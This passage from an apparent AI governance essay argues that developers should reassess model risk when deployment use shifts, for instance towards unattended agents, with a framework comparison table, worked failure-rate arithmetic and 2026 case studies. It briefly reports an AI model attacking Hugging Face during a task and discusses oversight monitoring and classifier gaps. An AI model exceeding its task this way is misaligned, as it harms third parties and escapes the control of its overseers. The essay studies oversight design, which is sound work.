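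| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for EU models | Decision every 6 months, with exemptions | Update after a material change | Update if it undermines the case for accepting the risk | Update if use materially increases risk, with no fixed deadline |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | No fixed interval | Review before launch at certain capability levels | No fixed trigger | Only large-scale internal deployment of some models |
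| EU code of practice | Every 6 months, with exemptions | Update, before release if the change is deliberate | Update after serious incidents or near misses | Update if it undermines the case for accepting the risk, within a reasonable time |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | None | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Provider investigates serious incidents | Only if the intended purpose changes |
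| California's SB 53 | Summaries of internal risk assessments, normally every 3 months | Report on new or substantially modified models | Report to the state | None for public use |

### Triggers from other fields

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of driving conditions in which it is meant to work. Outside those conditions, the system has to hand over to a driver or bring the car to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation. A developer could similarly define an AI agent's domain by its tasks, tools, permissions and supervision, and make the agent stop or ask for help outside it. The developer would have to reassess the risk before widening the domain, which would help prevent untested use from building up unnoticed.

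This works only for conditions the agent can detect. A car has sensors for rain, but an agent often can't tell whether anyone will read its report before acting on it, or whether a folder contains test data or real customer records. Permissions are easier to detect because the software that runs the agent can check them directly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device make some changes without a new application if the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what effect they could have. These plans cover changes to the device, but a developer could use the same idea for changes in the deployment mix by assessing in advance how far the mix can move without a new risk assessment.

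Take the invented rates and a limit of 0.3% on the overall rate. If q_s and q_u are the shares of supervised and unattended agents, written as fractions, the mix stays within the limit as long as

$$0.4\,q_s+1.9\,q_u\le 0.2$$

The failure rate is 0.1% for chat, 0.4 percentage points higher for supervised agents, and 1.9 points higher for unattended agents. The limit is 0.2 points above the chat rate. If supervised agents stay at 9% of use, unattended agents can grow to 8.6% of use before the developer has to reassess. If supervised agents grow to 35%, unattended agents can reach only 3.2%. A fixed limit on the unattended share would therefore be too strict for one mix or too loose for the other. The plan would also need to end if the model changed or a new context appeared, because the tested rates would no longer cover all use.

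*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes linking triggers to the reasons a developer considers a system safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in other industries usually write one before deployment and update it only occasionally, because revising it by hand is expensive. The paper suggests attaching safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case, an approach taken from UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may no longer hold, and software helps the developer find the parts of the argument that depend on that claim.

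A safety case for an agent might claim that a person approves nearly all irreversible actions, and the indicator could be the share of these actions that nobody approved. If that share rose from 0.1% to 5%, the developer would know which claim had failed and could reassess it without redoing the whole safety case. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for cyberattack capabilities, so it is still untested on changes in everyday agent use. It also can't detect a drop in supervision if the safety case never mentioned supervision.

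### The case for use-based triggers

Some conclusions about risk depend on how models are currently used, and should be reassessed when that use changes. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely to come from outside use than from use inside Anthropic. That is reasonable while Anthropic's own agents have unusual access to the training and testing of future models. The argument would be weaker if governments or banks came to rely on agents as heavily as Anthropic does, even if the model stayed the same. Anthropic expects its misalignment threshold to eventually become relevant to governments and other high-stakes settings.

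Anthropic already considers how much its models are used, and for what, when it assesses risk. In February 2026, it focused its analysis of sabotage risk on Claude Opus 4.6, partly because staff used it more than any other model, and noted its heavy use for coding, data generation and other agentic work. It would be odd to consider the amount of agentic use in an assessment but ignore large changes in it until the next report.

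Use can also change between scheduled reviews. OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments switched to Codex in about a month, so a review every three months could have missed the whole transition. Waiting for an incident is worse when failures are rare and severe, because a long period without one is weak evidence of safety.

Defenders of the current approach can argue that developers now release models so often that a separate use trigger is unnecessary. OpenAI released new models in July, September and November, and each release was a chance to look at current use. This is a good argument for a company that tests each model on a recent sample of real work. It is much weaker if the tests measure only what the model can do, because such tests don't show how many people have stopped supervising their agents. Businesses may also keep using older models after a new release, and many open-weight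 models stay in use without any developer monitoring them.

Product launches are the easiest trigger to start with, because a developer knows when it is about to remove an approval step, give an agent access to email or make an agent run overnight. A rule requiring an assessment before such a launch would not need a statistical alarm, and the EU code already comes close to requiring one for deliberate changes to a model.

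### Objections

Full assessments take a lot of work. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, and the company's experience with its three-month interval suggests that assessing more often can lower the quality of the assessments. Monitoring also takes compute, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But OpenAI introduced that monitoring mainly to catch dangerous behaviour, and counting deployment contexts should take far less compute.

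A developer can limit the work by responding in stages. It could first reweight existing test results to the new mix, which takes little more than arithmetic, then run new tests only if the estimate has risen, and redo the full assessment only if those tests confirm the increase. The choice of threshold also affects when reassessments happen. In the invented example, reassessing each time the share of unattended agents doubled would lead to three reassessments in a year, at 2%, 4% and 8%. The growth from 8% to 15% would trigger none, although it adds about seven times as much risk as the growth from 1% to 2%. Reassessing each time the reweighted rate rose by another 0.1 percentage points would also lead to three reassessments, but at roughly even intervals through the year.

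Gaming is harder to prevent, because the developer usually decides what counts as unattended. Suppose unattended agents make up 15% of use, and the developer adds an automated reviewer to two-thirds of them and relabels those as supervised. The reported share of unattended agents falls to 5%. If the developer also applies the supervised agent's failure rate of 0.5% to the relabelled runs, the estimated overall rate falls from 0.525% to 0.375%. Some of that fall might be real, since automated review can block dangerous actions, but the developer would have to measure the new rate before claiming it. Relabelling would be easier to spot if the definitions were fixed in advance and an outside auditor checked a sample of logs.

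If a trigger raises too many false alarms, staff could also learn to dismiss it. A developer can avoid many false alarms by setting the threshold on estimated risk rather than on the size of the change, as described in the previous section. Growth in untested uses still needs a separate trigger.

The most serious objection to these triggers is that the organisation with the duty to reassess often can't see the change, especially when other companies build agents on its API. The customer can much more easily notice that it has stopped reviewing an agent's work. The EU AI Act partly follows this logic by requiring organisations that deploy high-risk systems to monitor them and, where relevant, inform the provider. API contracts could do the same for agents by requiring customers to tell the provider when they remove human approval from irreversible actions. Small customers might ignore such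 a clause, but a few large ones can account for much of the riskiest use.

### Has changed use ever prompted a reassessment?

No developer appears to have publicly reported reassessing the risk of an unchanged model because people had started using it differently. The best-documented responses of 2026 had other causes.

In July and August, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after two developments, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task, and early tests suggested that the upcoming Astra model might reach the critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's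 *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The growing use of agents may have made an incident like the Hugging Face attack more likely, but that growth alone didn't prompt these steps.

Anthropic also acted after incidents in test environments run by other organisations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused some training environments for review and extended its monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its frontier models. The wider monitoring should make later changes in internal use easier to notice, so the response to these incidents may have made it more practical to use such changes as a trigger for a new risk assessment.

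A scheduled review can change a conclusion. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an outside commentary, recounts that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August report. Anthropic's policy required the review, which came six months after its first Risk Report. The commentary also describes a gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months, longer than the maximum time between reports. A regular review can evidently miss a problem that continuous monitoring of the safeguard might have caught.

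Anthropic's test of auto mode comes closest to an assessment prompted by use. Knowing that it was about to change how closely many people supervised their agents, the company compared how often auto mode and human approval stopped dangerous commands. This comparison is narrower than an estimate of how often the same agents would misbehave in real use after the switch.

Developers may also have carried out unpublished reassessments. Under the EU code, they send their Model Reports to the Commission's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full. A company could have updated its report because customers began leaving agents unattended, and the public might never know.
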